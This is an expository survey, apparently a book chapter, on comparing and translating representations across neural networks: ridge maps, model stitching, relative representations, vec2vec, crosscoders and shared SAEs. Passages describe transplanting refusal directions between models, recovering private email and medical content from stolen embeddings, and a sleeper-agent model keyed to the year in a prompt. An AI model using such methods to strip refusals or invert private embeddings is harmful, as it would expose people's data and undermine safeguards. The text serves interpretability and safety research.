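Suppose two sentences have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in one model, and (0, 2) and (−1, 0) in the other. Without an offset, the least-squares map from the first model to the second has rows (0, 2) and (−1, 0) and reproduces both targets exactly. The best rotation is a quarter turn, which matches both directions but cannot double the first vector's length. A third sentence, not used in the fitting, can test the two maps.

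| First model | Second model | Least-squares prediction | Rotation prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| (1, 1), not used in fitting | (−1, 1.8) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 1) |

A least-squares map can generally fit any targets when there are no more inputs than dimensions, so only the last row is evidence for the map. Researchers therefore measure explained variance (R²) on new inputs.

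A rotation is a stricter test than a least-squares map because it cannot amplify anything. If the first model encodes a feature faintly, a least-squares map can multiply it by 100 to match the second model. Ridge regression is a common compromise that adds λ‖W‖² to the error to discourage large weights.

### Carrying a tool across a map

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted ridge maps for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In each source model they computed a refusal direction, the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. They translated this direction into the target model's space, added it to the target's activations on harmless prompts, and counted refusals. Recovery is the resulting increase in refusals divided by the increase from adding the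 target's own refusal direction.

A map fitted on 5,400 ordinary questions gave 54% recovery. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised recovery to 102%. A map fitted only on school mathematics problems gave 2%, and random directions gave at most 1%. The comparison with random directions matters because, in earlier work by Syed that the team cites, a translated direction changed behaviour about as much as random ones did.

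The map also has to be fitted on inputs that resemble those the tool works on. A translated direction for picking correct answers recovered only 16% of its effect on ARC, a set of science questions, even though the fitting data included 600 ARC questions. The direction works on a question followed by a candidate answer, but the map had been fitted only on questions. Adding text in that format to the fitting data raised recovery to 88%.

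Ridge regression multiplies each principal component of the fitting data by s/(s + λ), where s is the data's total squared spread along that component and λ is the ridge penalty. Suppose λ is 10 and a tool is made up equally of two components with spreads of 990 and 1. The map keeps 99% of the first component and 9% of the second. If the models differ by a rotation, the translated tool then points about 40 degrees away from the correct direction. Armstrong and colleagues define a coverage score as the tool's length after this shrinkage divided by its length before, which is 0.70 in this example. In their refusal experiments, runs with coverage of at least 0.95 averaged 99% recovery, and runs below 0.8 averaged 4%.

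Coverage also explains why maps often fail on new subjects. Maps fitted on one subject had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that subject and −1.94 on the other eight. A single map fitted on all nine reached 0.47. A map may therefore fail only because its fitting data were too narrow. High coverage doesn't guarantee that a map will work, since the proof behind the score assumes that the two models are linearly related on the inputs in question.

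### Model stitching

Model stitching joins the front of one network to the back of another. The front network processes an input up to a chosen layer, a small layer called the stitch converts the activation, and the back network's remaining layers produce the answer. Researchers train only the stitch. If the combination performs about as well as the back network on its own, they call the two networks compatible at that layer.

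*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to train the stitch. Direct matching makes the stitch's output resemble the back network's own activations, as the maps above do. Task-loss matching trains the stitch on the final answers, so it may produce any activations that lead to the right answer. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that task-loss matching, unlike direct matching, often rates a layer as more similar to a different layer of the same network than to itself. The paper attributes this to the stitch producing activations unlike those the back network normally receives.

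### Relative representations

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid fitting a map at all. They choose a set of inputs called anchors and describe every other input by its cosine similarity to each of them:

r(x) = (cos(x, a₁), cos(x, a₂), …, cos(x, aₖ)).

Here x and the a's are activations from one model. Two models given the same k anchors both produce k numbers, even if their widths differ. In the earlier rotation example, the activation (2, 1) has the relative representation (0.89, 0.45) when the anchors are at (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the rotated model, the activation is (0.4, 2.2) and the anchors are at (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), which gives the same two cosines.

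The method works only to the extent that the angles between vectors match in the two models. Rotating or uniformly scaling a space doesn't change the cosines between its vectors, but stretching it unevenly or translating it does. Moschella and colleagues tested the method on FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of word vectors, using 300 words as anchors. It raised the average cosine between the two vectors for the same word from 0.01 to 0.86.

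Networks can also be joined without training a stitch if the back part is trained on relative representations from the start. Using translated reviews as anchors, a classifier of English product reviews scored 90 out of 100 with its own English encoder, 83 with a Spanish one and 66 with a Japanese one. With ordinary activations, the Spanish and Japanese scores were 44 and 49. Results on ImageNet pictures were weaker, and one classifier's score fell from 79 to 31 when it was given another network's representations. There may have been too few anchors, since the worst losses involved the only network whose activations had more dimensions than there were anchors. A successor, *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026), learns the anchors and replaces the cosine with a measure that first evens out the variance in different directions.

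### Translating embeddings without pairs

Methods that use anchors still need a small set of paired inputs. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, which translates between text embedding models without any pairs. These models turn a whole passage into one vector, usually for search. Vec2vec needs only a large collection of vectors from each model, and the two collections can come from different texts.

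Each model has an input adapter leading into a common space and an output adapter leading out of it, with a shared network in between. Training combines four losses:

- The adversarial loss uses extra networks that try to tell translated vectors from real ones, while the translator learns to fool them. The same contest takes place inside the common space.
- The reconstruction loss requires a vector to survive the trip into the common space and back to its own model.
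- The cycle-consistency loss requires a vector translated to the other model and back to end up where it began.
- The vector space preservation loss requires the dot products between vectors to stay the same after translation.

The adversarial loss alone is not enough, because a translator could satisfy it by turning each passage's vector into a realistic vector for some other passage. In an ablation on one pair of models, removing either of the last two losses reduced the rate of correct matches to zero.

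Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages per model from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. In 82–100% of cases, depending on the models, a translated vector was closer to the right target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. Some of those matches were easy, because three of the models derive from BERT and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. Between models with different origins, untranslated vectors matched 0% of the time, and translation with vec2vec still raised that to 82–100%.

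Performance varied far more on medical records, from 1% to 100%. In the worst case, translating from the model GTR to the model E5, the average cosine similarity to the right target was still 0.82. On the original data, a baseline that almost never found the right match between these two models also averaged 0.83, so a high cosine similarity is poor evidence of a good translation.

The method poses a privacy risk because someone who steals a database of vectors may be able to recover part of what they encode without access to the model that made them. Jha and colleagues translated the vectors of 50 emails from the energy company Enron, then used an existing method to reconstruct text from them. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o classified 80% of the reconstructions as revealing something about the original email. The wording was rough, but the reconstructions included names, dates, financial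 information and lunch orders.

The team also tried to infer diseases from patient records, choosing ten of 2,673 descriptions for each record. The ten included at least one correct disease 36% of the time when vectors were translated from a model called Granite to one called GTE, compared with 13% without translation. When the original text was embedded directly, the two models reached 76% and 100%.

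Vec2vec has no paired examples to memorise, so its success is better evidence of shared structure than the success of a map fitted to pairs. However, the evidence is limited to embedding models, and both training collections came from the same source. Training was unstable, so the team kept the best of several attempts. In one test, the match rate was 81% with 50,000 vectors from one of the models, but 1% with 10,000. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations instead.

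### One pair of adapters per model

Translating directly between every two of 20 models takes 380 maps, one for each direction. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) instead connect each model to a common dense space with one linear encoder and one linear decoder, so 20 models need 40 maps. Applying Llama's encoder and then Qwen's decoder translates from Llama to Qwen.

The researchers trained the space on four language models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. They used only passages that end at a token boundary in every model, because the models divide text into different tokens. Training required each activation to be recoverable after being mapped into the space, and to be convertible into the other models' activations. It also made the different models' vectors for the same passage more similar and those for different passages less similar. The researchers then froze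 the space and attached a fifth model, OLMo, by training only its adapters to match the average position of the first four.

Probes trained in the common space on the four original models also worked on OLMo, which was added later. The probes detect nine properties of text, such as toxicity and sentiment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they averaged 0.966 on the original models and 0.959 on OLMo. The probe for bias transferred less well, scoring at least 0.956 on each original model but only 0.853 on OLMo.

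These results apply only to models that passed a screening test. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a ridge map from each candidate to a Llama model and kept the candidates whose translated activations usually matched the right passage among 4,096. The models they kept scored at least 90%, while the rest scored 5% or less. A linear map at a middle layer evidently does not work for every pair of models.

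The researchers also used the space to stitch models together. They translated an activation from one model (the front) and passed it to the upper layers of another (the back). The combined model predicted the same next token as the back model alone 72–88% of the time, always more often than the two original models matched each other. With Llama as the front and Qwen as the back, the combined model identified itself as Qwen. Behaviour can thus depend heavily on the back model, so a successful stitch provides little evidence of how the front model would have behaved.

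### What a working map does not prove

Two models can represent different things even when a map between them works. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) trained one network to recognise plain background colours and another to recognise grey handwritten digits. They then assigned a digit to each colour and trained a stitch from the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network, using images that contained colour but no shapes. The combined network was 100% accurate, compared with the digit network's 99% on real digits.

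Even random noise, grouped into well-separated clusters with one per class, produced 100% accuracy when a stitch fed it into the later layers of an ImageNet network. The stitch only had to map each cluster to a region that the network assigns to the right class, and it learned this matching from the training labels. Smith and colleagues also stitched a digit network to itself in a way that made it classify every 7 as an 8.

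Matching models directly doesn't require labels, but the problem can remain if two kinds of information always occur together in the data. If every 7 has a green background, a map can predict much of a digit network's activation from colour alone. Testing the map on images where colour and digit vary independently would reveal this.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a more general control. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the front network's activation is almost the same as for the original. They then train the stitch on these substitutes to reproduce the back network's own response to each one. If the back network relies on a feature that the front network doesn't respond to, it responds differently to inputs that produce nearly identical activations in the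 front network, and the stitch cannot reproduce those responses. This method exposed differences that ordinary stitching had missed, although the experiments used only small image classifiers.

A flexible map may also compute something that the first model never represented. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network to measure how much the stitch learns by itself. As another control, Armstrong and colleagues built the tool in the target model from the same unlabelled prompts. This worked nearly as well as translation for refusal (97% recovery) but failed completely for correct answers on ARC. The translated direction recovered 88% on ARC, so it must have brought information from the source model.

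A map between two models' spaces can have a good average fit, such as a high CKA, and still lose a rare concept that accounts for little of the variance. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SharedSAE* that their averages give too little weight to rare tokens. Testing the map on inputs that contain the concept can reveal such a loss, preferably by transferring a tool for that concept from one model to the other.

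### Maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version

A fine-tuned model mostly keeps its base model's coordinates, so researchers can compare the two without a map. Fitting a map from the base model's activations to the fine-tuned model's can still help by removing any shift in coordinates. Subtracting the map's prediction from the fine-tuned model's actual activation leaves a residual, which may reflect what training changed.

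A linear map W from one model's space to another's can absorb a difference between the models, so that the difference doesn't appear in the residual. Suppose the first coordinate measures how harmful a request is and the second measures the tendency to refuse. The base model represents harm but never refuses, so a harmful request gives (2, 0). After safety training the same request gives (2, 2), and harmless requests give (0, 0) in both models. A linear map that sends (1, 0) to (1, 1) fits these points with no residual, even though the model has gone from complying to refusing. Subtracting the base model's vector for the harmful request from the trained model's gives (0, 2), which is the change. The change is also visible in how W differs from the identity, so researchers should examine that difference as well as the residual.

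Fitting the map only on harmless requests creates a different problem, because the first coordinate never varies in that data. A ridge map therefore gives it no weight and predicts (0, 0) for the harmful request. The residual is (2, 2), which wrongly suggests that recognising harm is also new. Penalising W − I instead of W, where I is the identity matrix, solves this in the example. The map then leaves directions that don't vary in the fitting data unchanged and predicts (2, 0), so the residual is (0, 2).

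An experiment by Ognev and colleagues may be a real case of absorption. They trained a new encoder and decoder to connect the instruction-tuned version of a small Llama model to a frozen dictionary, which had been trained on four base models, including the tuned model's parent. The dictionary reconstructed the tuned model's activations as well as an SAE trained specifically for that model, with 1.006 times the explained variance. This supports reusing the dictionary, but it doesn't show that instruction tuning added nothing, because the new encoder and decoder could have adapted to whatever had changed.

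The same caution applies to tools that transfer well. Armstrong and colleagues transferred sentiment and correctness tools between base and instruction-tuned models, and the tools recovered most of their effect when the fitting data was suitable. But base models can presumably already distinguish good reviews from bad ones. The team did not test the refusal direction on the base models, where a failure to transfer might have revealed something that later training added.

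## Using a third model's embedding as the common space

Researchers can describe each part of a model by the inputs that activate it most, use an outside model to turn that description into a vector, and compare the vectors of parts from different models without fitting a map between them. The parts can be neurons, the filters of an image network, or SAE latents. If a neuron in each of two networks responds most strongly to pictures of zebras, both end up near the outside model's vector for zebras, even if the networks have different widths and coordinates. Most of this work concerns image classifiers because CLIP embeds pictures and captions in the same space, which lets researchers search a network's neurons by typing a word.

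### How SemanticLens works

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, turn each neuron into a vector in three steps:

1. Run a large collection of images through the model and keep those that activate the neuron most, usually 30.
2. Crop each image to the region responsible for the activation.
3. Embed each crop with the outside model F and take the average. For crops x₁ to xₘ, the neuron's vector is ϑ = (F(x₁) + F(x₂) + … + F(xₘ)) / m.

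Averaging weakens whatever the crops don't share. If one dog stands on a lawn and another lies on a sofa, the lawn and the sofa have little effect on the average.

To search for a concept, the researcher embeds a text such as "watermark" as a vector p and looks for the neuron with the highest value of

cos(p, ϑ) − cos(p₀, ϑ),

where p₀ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The subtraction removes the similarity that a neuron would have to any caption. Labelling works the same way with a fixed list of concepts. Each neuron gets the label with the highest score, or none if every score is too low. In ResNet50v2, a classifier trained on the ImageNet pictures, this procedure gave 146 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer the label "dog". It found none for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford.

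To check the labels, Dreyer and colleagues generated pictures of every concept on the list and measured how strongly each set activated the neuron. A label scores 1 if its pictures activate the neuron more than any other label's do, and 0 if they activate it least. With three different lists, labels for ResNet50v2 averaged 0.45 to 0.75, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for random labels. Labels for an older network, VGG-13, averaged 0.39 to 0.58, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for random labels. The labels are informative on average, but many of them must be poor.

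### Comparing and auditing models

The overlap between two models M and N is the average, over M's neurons, of the similarity to the closest neuron in N:

S(M → N) = (1/|M|) Σ max cos(ϑ, ϑ′).

The sum runs over the neuron vectors ϑ in M, |M| is their number, and the maximum is over the vectors ϑ′ in N. Suppose M has neurons at (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and N has only the first two. Every neuron in N has an exact match in M, so S(N → M) is 1. In the other direction, the best match for (0, 1) has a cosine of 0.6, so S(M → N) is 2.6 / 3, or about 0.87. Because the score depends on direction, researchers can use it to check whether one model's concepts are a subset of the other's. But the score is an average, so it can hide a rare difference. In a layer of 2,048 neurons, one neuron with no counterpart at all lowers the score by only about 0.0005, so researchers should also look at the worst-matched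 neurons individually.

Dreyer and colleagues used this score to compare image classifiers. ResNets of similar size overlapped more than ResNets of different sizes. Models from the same family did not always overlap most, as ResNet50's last layer overlapped more with VGG-16's than with that of the smaller ResNet34. Training also made a difference. ResNet50 and ResNet50v2 have the same architecture, but the first trained for 90 epochs (passes through the data) and the second for 600. ResNet50v2 had the highest overlap with the other versions, while ResNet50's overlap was generally low.

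Comparing individual neurons in ResNet50 and ResNet50v2 shows differences that a CKA score could not have revealed. Both networks have neurons for birds. ResNet50 also has a neuron for mop-like textures, which it uses to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while ResNet50v2 has a neuron specific to the Komondor.

The same tools can check whether a model relies on the right evidence. For the class "ox", the team listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. They labelled the neurons that contributed most to ox predictions in ResNet50v2 and found neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in ImageNet's pictures of oxen. They then generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. With only one of the three present, the network's "ox" output still separated real oxen from the generated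 pictures almost perfectly (an AUC above 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). With all three present, the AUC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the network's top five predictions for more than half of the pictures. In an audit of 26 other classes, predictions for every class relied partly on spurious or background features, such as snow for "shovel".

A second audit examined a VGG-16 trained to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and found neurons for plasters, rulers and reddened skin. The team removed 40 of the 512 neurons in the second-to-last layer. Adding a red tint to pictures of lesions other than melanoma still reduced the pruned network's accuracy by over 20%, so the labels must have missed other neurons that carried the same information. The network became much less sensitive to such artefacts only after it was retrained on pictures with them added.

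### Building the space from a base model

ConceptEvo, which Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) describe in *Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training*, has no outside model. It builds the common space from the neurons of one well-trained network, the base model. The method collects the ten pictures that activate each neuron most and pairs up neurons that have pictures in common. It then learns a vector of 30 numbers for each neuron. For a pair n and m, with r standing for a few randomly chosen neurons, training minimises

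−log σ(vₙ·vₘ) − Σ log(1 − σ(vₙ·vᵣ)) − Σ log(1 − σ(vₘ·vᵣ)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term pulls the pair together, and the others push both neurons away from the random ones.

Next, the method learns a vector for each picture, so that the average of the vectors for a neuron's top pictures approximates that neuron's vector. It can then place a neuron from any other network, or from an earlier stage of training, by averaging the vectors of that neuron's top pictures. SemanticLens places neurons the same way, but uses CLIP's vectors for the pictures.

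To test the space, Park and colleagues showed 260 people sets of six neurons, each represented by example pictures. Five neurons came from one cluster and the sixth was random. Participants picked out the ones that belonged together, and their choices matched the clusters with an AUC of 0.90 for neurons from the base model and 0.86 for neurons from different models and stages of training. The space also revealed a failure in a VGG16 trained at five times the recommended learning rate. Almost all the neurons in its last convolutional layer came to respond to backgrounds, and 40 more epochs did not restore the lost concepts.

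However, the space captures only the distinctions that the base model makes. If the base model does not distinguish two dog breeds, neurons that separate those breeds in a better network may be mapped to the same place. This is a serious limitation for studying fine-tuning, because a space built from the original model may have no separate place for a concept that the new training added.

A forerunner from 2018, Fong and Vedaldi's *Net2Vec*, starts from labelled concepts instead of neurons. It uses pictures annotated with concepts such as objects, parts and colours to learn, for each concept, the weights over a layer's filters that best detect it. These weights are the concept's vector. Networks with different numbers of filters have vectors of different lengths, so Fong and Vedaldi first compute the cosine similarity between every two concepts within each network, then compare the resulting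 tables. This is close to RSA, with concepts in place of inputs. The tables can also be compared with those from Word2Vec, which has only processed text. The method can show, for instance, that two networks relate "dog" to other concepts differently, but it cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled.

### Comparing visual concepts without an outside model

*Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) tests whether one model's activations can predict another's concepts. Its method, RSVC, takes pictures from one class at a time and cuts them into patches. It approximates the first model's activations A as a product UW, where the rows of W are ten concept directions and U records how strongly each concept is present in each patch. A linear regression then predicts those strengths from the second model's activations on the same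 patches, with a penalty that favors using few neurons. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.

To test RSVC on a known difference, the team trained two networks to identify birds in pictures that sometimes contained a small pink square. For one network, the square appeared only on pictures of the common eider, a sea duck, so it was a useful clue. For the other, it appeared at random on all species. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, and the second network's activations predicted it with a correlation of about zero. Two other concepts from the first network had high similarity scores, as expected.

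Unlike SemanticLens, RSVC can detect a distinction that CLIP doesn't make, and it uses all the patches instead of only those with the strongest activations. Kondapaneni and colleagues warn that two concepts can have the same top images but be uncorrelated on the rest. Fong and Vedaldi raised a related objection in 2018, when they found that the single best filter for a concept often failed to respond to many of the pictures containing it. The usual display of top images hides these failures. But RSVC needs a new regression for every pair of models, while SemanticLens embeds each model only once. Like other fitted maps, the regression may also construct a concept that the second model never uses.

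### Labelled concepts for language models

CLIP has no ready counterpart for language models, but one substitute is to compare written descriptions of their SAE latents. A text embedding model turns each latent's automatically generated label, such as "chess-related terminology", into a vector, and latents from different models can then be matched by cosine similarity. *Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend and colleagues, 2025) uses such embeddings to search within a single labelled dictionary, finding the descriptions closest to a typed query.

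Comparing two models this way loses information when a few passages become a phrase and again when the phrase becomes a vector. A latent for refusing a request and one for apologising to a customer might look identical because both are described as "polite apologies". Two runs of the labelling software may also describe the same latent differently. A close match between descriptions is therefore weak evidence by itself that the models share a concept, but it is a reason to compare the latents' activations.

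Puri and colleagues mainly propose labelling one dictionary well and fitting new models onto it. Their "Concept Atlas" is an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on Google's small model Gemma 2 2B and labelled automatically. To add a new model, they run 500,000 short texts through both models and record the highest activation of each neuron and each latent on each text, so they don't have to match up tokens. They then use the Procrustes method to fit a rotation-like map between the two sets of activations. A query is a list with a 1 for each relevant latent and 0 elsewhere. The map turns this list into a score for every neuron in the new model, and these scores also serve as a steering vector.

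In one test, the researchers mapped neurons of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron, they wrote texts about its concept, turned the atlas's response to those texts into a query, and checked how high the original neuron ranked in the results. The mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right neuron always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was 0.97. It was 0.80 for a simplified version of SemanticLens and 0.03 for an ordinary least-squares map. But the researchers kept only 454 neurons with reliable descriptions. Their chance score of 0.015 matches a random ranking of 454 candidates, and finding the right neuron in the whole layer would be harder.

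Steering with vectors from the atlas also made models mention a concept more often, though the effect varied. At the best steering strength, applying the vectors to five Llama layers at once closed 85% of the gap between the normal mention rate and 100%. In GPT-2 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, they closed only about 24% of the gap. Random directions closed less than 2% in each case.

The translations were almost equally accurate for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama. The team measured how well a translated latent picked out the texts that activate the original, and the two versions' scores differed by at most 0.01 at each of the five layers tested. This is encouraging for reusing labels, but we can learn little from it about what instruction tuning changed. The scores are averages over 100 randomly chosen latents on ordinary text, and each version had its own map, which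 could compensate for some of the difference.

Other projects share labels in different ways. SharedSAE gives several models a single dictionary, so one set of labels works for all of them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) names concepts before training, rather than after as is usual. It annotates 1.5 trillion tokens of text with over 33,000 named concepts, which then guide the model's training. Two models trained on the same annotations would share a vocabulary from the start, at least for those concepts.

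### Where the outside space misleads

Averaging the embeddings of a neuron's top examples doesn't give a sensible vector if the neuron responds to two unrelated things. Suppose the outside model places chess at (1, 0) and cats at (0, 1), and a neuron responds to both. Its vector then depends on how many of its 30 top examples are about chess and how many are about cats.

| Chess examples | Cat examples | Similarity to chess | Similarity to cats |
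|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A neuron that responds to both chess and cats looks like it responds only to chess if 27 of its 30 examples are of chess. With 15 of each, it lies halfway between the two concepts, and its nearest label may be a third concept that it never responds to. If another model has separate neurons for chess and cats, neither closely matches this one, even though the two models represent the same things. ConceptEvo also places such neurons between their concepts. SemanticLens can flag the problem by dividing a neuron's examples into two clusters and computing 1 minus the cosine similarity between them. It is better to keep the clusters as separate vectors, or to use SAE latents, which are meant to respond to one thing each.

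The outside model can also miss a distinction that matters. If it gives two kinds of input the same vector, a neuron that responds only to the first kind will look the same as one that responds only to the second. Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions for their melanoma audit, presumably because a general model doesn't distinguish moles well enough. The choice also matters among general models. With otherwise identical settings, the average label score was 0.54 with one version of CLIP and 0.49 with another. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) models image-text embeddings on the assumption that a concept may have one direction for pictures and another for words. If so, a text query can miss a neuron that a picture would have found. Similar problems can arise with text embeddings. Suppose a language model trained as a sleeper agent has one neuron for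 prompts dated 2023 and another for prompts dated 2024. An embedding model built for search might give both sets of prompts nearly the same vector, because they are about the same subjects. Comparing the neurons' activations on prompts that differ only in the year would reveal the difference.

The third problem is that two models can share a concept but use it differently. A neuron's vector in this space depends only on the inputs that activate it, not on how its activation affects the rest of the network. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of stripes on a zebra and stripes on a fish, which the outside model embeds similarly but which lead a classifier to predict different animals.

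A common space built from the inputs that most activate each neuron can miss the main effect of safety training, even when it describes those inputs correctly. Suppose a base model has a neuron that responds to requests for help with building weapons, and later layers use it to produce a relevant answer. Safety training then changes only the later layers, so that the same neuron leads to a refusal. Its top inputs are the same as before, so the similarity between the old neuron and the new one is exactly 1. The similarity would still be 1 if training had also doubled the neuron's activation on every input, because the order of the inputs would not have changed. Even a new neuron that causes refusals could go unnoticed. Harmful requests would activate it most, so its vector would lie close to that of the neuron that already responded to them.

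To find such a change, researchers have to measure how each part affects the output. SemanticLens's audits use relevance scores, which estimate how much each neuron contributed to a prediction. They showed, for example, that ResNet50v2 relied on palm trees to recognise oxen, while a VGG-16 did not. ConceptEvo estimates whether the change in a neuron between two stages of training raises the score of a given class. In one VGG16, a neuron switched from responding to orange circles to responding to hands, and this change favoured the answer "bow tie" for 92% of the bow-tie pictures, most of which show a person wearing one. *BehaviorBox* (2025) includes behaviour in the common space itself. It joins an embedding of each word in its context to the probabilities that the language models assign to that word, then trains an SAE on the combined vectors, so that its latents can identify kinds of text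 that one model predicts better than another.

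## One dictionary of features shared by several models

A dictionary of features can be a common space if each latent, such as number 500, stands for the same concept in every model. Training an SAE on each model separately and matching the latents afterwards recovers only part of what the models share, because even two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features.

### Matching separately trained dictionaries

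Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same text in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across the two SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

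Only 42% of the 32,768 latents were shared. SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Training more SAEs on Pythia-160m reduced the proportion of latents without a counterpart only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the others.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly reliably which passages would activate it. The latent it was paired with responded to characters embedded in longer words. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable features.

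The overlap depends on the design. Longer training increased it, while more latents reduced it. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty agreed more than those that keep the *k* strongest latents. Earlier studies of small penalty-trained SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of latents shared. The 30% figure therefore doesn't apply to all SAEs, but the larger dictionaries needed for larger models do seem less stable. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features a model truly uses.

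Latents from different models have to be matched by their activity, since their vectors are in different coordinates. Ognev and colleagues trained separate SAEs on four small language models and correlated how strongly the latents activated on the same text. Even though several latents could be matched to the same partner, the median correlation between best matches was only 0.45. It was 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same Qwen model from different starting points. This comparison covers only one pair of SAEs, but it suggests that much of the mismatch isn't caused by differences between the models. A latent with no match is therefore weak evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

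### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the matching problem by training one dictionary on both models at once. For each token, its encoder reads both models' activations and computes a single strength for each latent:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · hᴬ + eᵢᴮ · hᴮ + bᵢ).

Here hᴬ and hᴮ are the two activations, eᵢᴬ and eᵢᴮ are the latent's encoder vectors, and bᵢ is a constant. Each model has its own decoder, which uses these strengths to reconstruct that model's activation. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write out the loss for two models:

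‖hᴬ − ĥᴬ‖² + ‖hᴮ − ĥᴮ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third penalizes each latent by its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two decoder vectors, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. Lengthening the vectors while shrinking the strengths doesn't lower this penalty, so the lengths can vary, unlike in an ordinary SAE. Each vector's length shows how much the corresponding model relies on the latent. If the length is zero, the latent plays no part in reconstructing that model's activations.

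Suppose both models read a rude sentence in French. Latent 1 stands for French and has strength 2, while latent 2 stands for rudeness and has strength 1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vector of latent 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Decoder vector of latent 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Reconstruction | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Actual activation | (2.1, 0) | (1, 2.2) |
| Squared error | 0.01 | 0.04 |

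With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × [2 × (1 + 1) + 1 × (0 + 1)] = 0.5, and the total loss is 0.55. Latent 1 points in a different direction in each model, but a crosscoder treats two directions as the same concept if they are active on the same inputs. The models can therefore have different coordinates and even different widths.

A reader's comment on Kissane and colleagues' *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024) describes a crosscoder as an SAE trained on the two models' concatenated activations. This is nearly right, but the penalty differs. Such an SAE would penalize the length of the combined decoder vector. If a latent has a vector of length 1 in each model, the combined length is √2, or about 1.41, whereas two separate latents, one per model, would have a total length of 2. The penalty would therefore favor shared latents. A crosscoder instead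 adds the two lengths, which gives 2 in both cases, so its penalty doesn't push latents to be shared when the models differ.

The replication compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384 latents and 400 million tokens. With an average of 81 latents active per token, the crosscoder explained about 78% of the variance in each model. Most latents had decoder vectors of similar length in the two models, and the vast majority of these pointed in nearly the same direction. Lindsey and colleagues had found the same with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The loss does not require the directions to agree, so this is further evidence that fine-tuning leaves most of a model's feature directions in place.

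### Lining up the text

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but models from different developers often split text differently. One may read "1989" as a single token and another as "198" followed by "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, line them up as follows:

1. Compare the next token of each model as plain text. If they match, pair their activations and move on.
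2. If they don't match, extend whichever piece of text is shorter by one token and compare again. Here "198" becomes "1989".
3. Once the pieces match, keep only the activation at the last token of each.

The last token is the right one to use because language models process text from left to right. At "198" the second model hasn't processed the final 9, so its activation there can't represent the year. The method still assumes that a model that processes "1989" as two tokens ends up with an activation comparable to that of a model that processes it as one.

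The procedure fully aligned about 99% of 1,000 sample texts for both pairs of models tested. Ognev and colleagues extended it to four models at once and found that 93% of the matched pieces were a single token in every model. The rare failures were mostly in long strings of digits and in scripts such as Khmer, whose characters some models split into fragments.

A base model and its chat version usually split text the same way, but they may need different formatting. Kissane's team found that the special markers in Gemma's official chat format often kept the base model from working properly, so they used plain speaker labels instead. They suspected that some chat-specific latents respond mostly to the special markers. If so, using plain labels would hide those latents.

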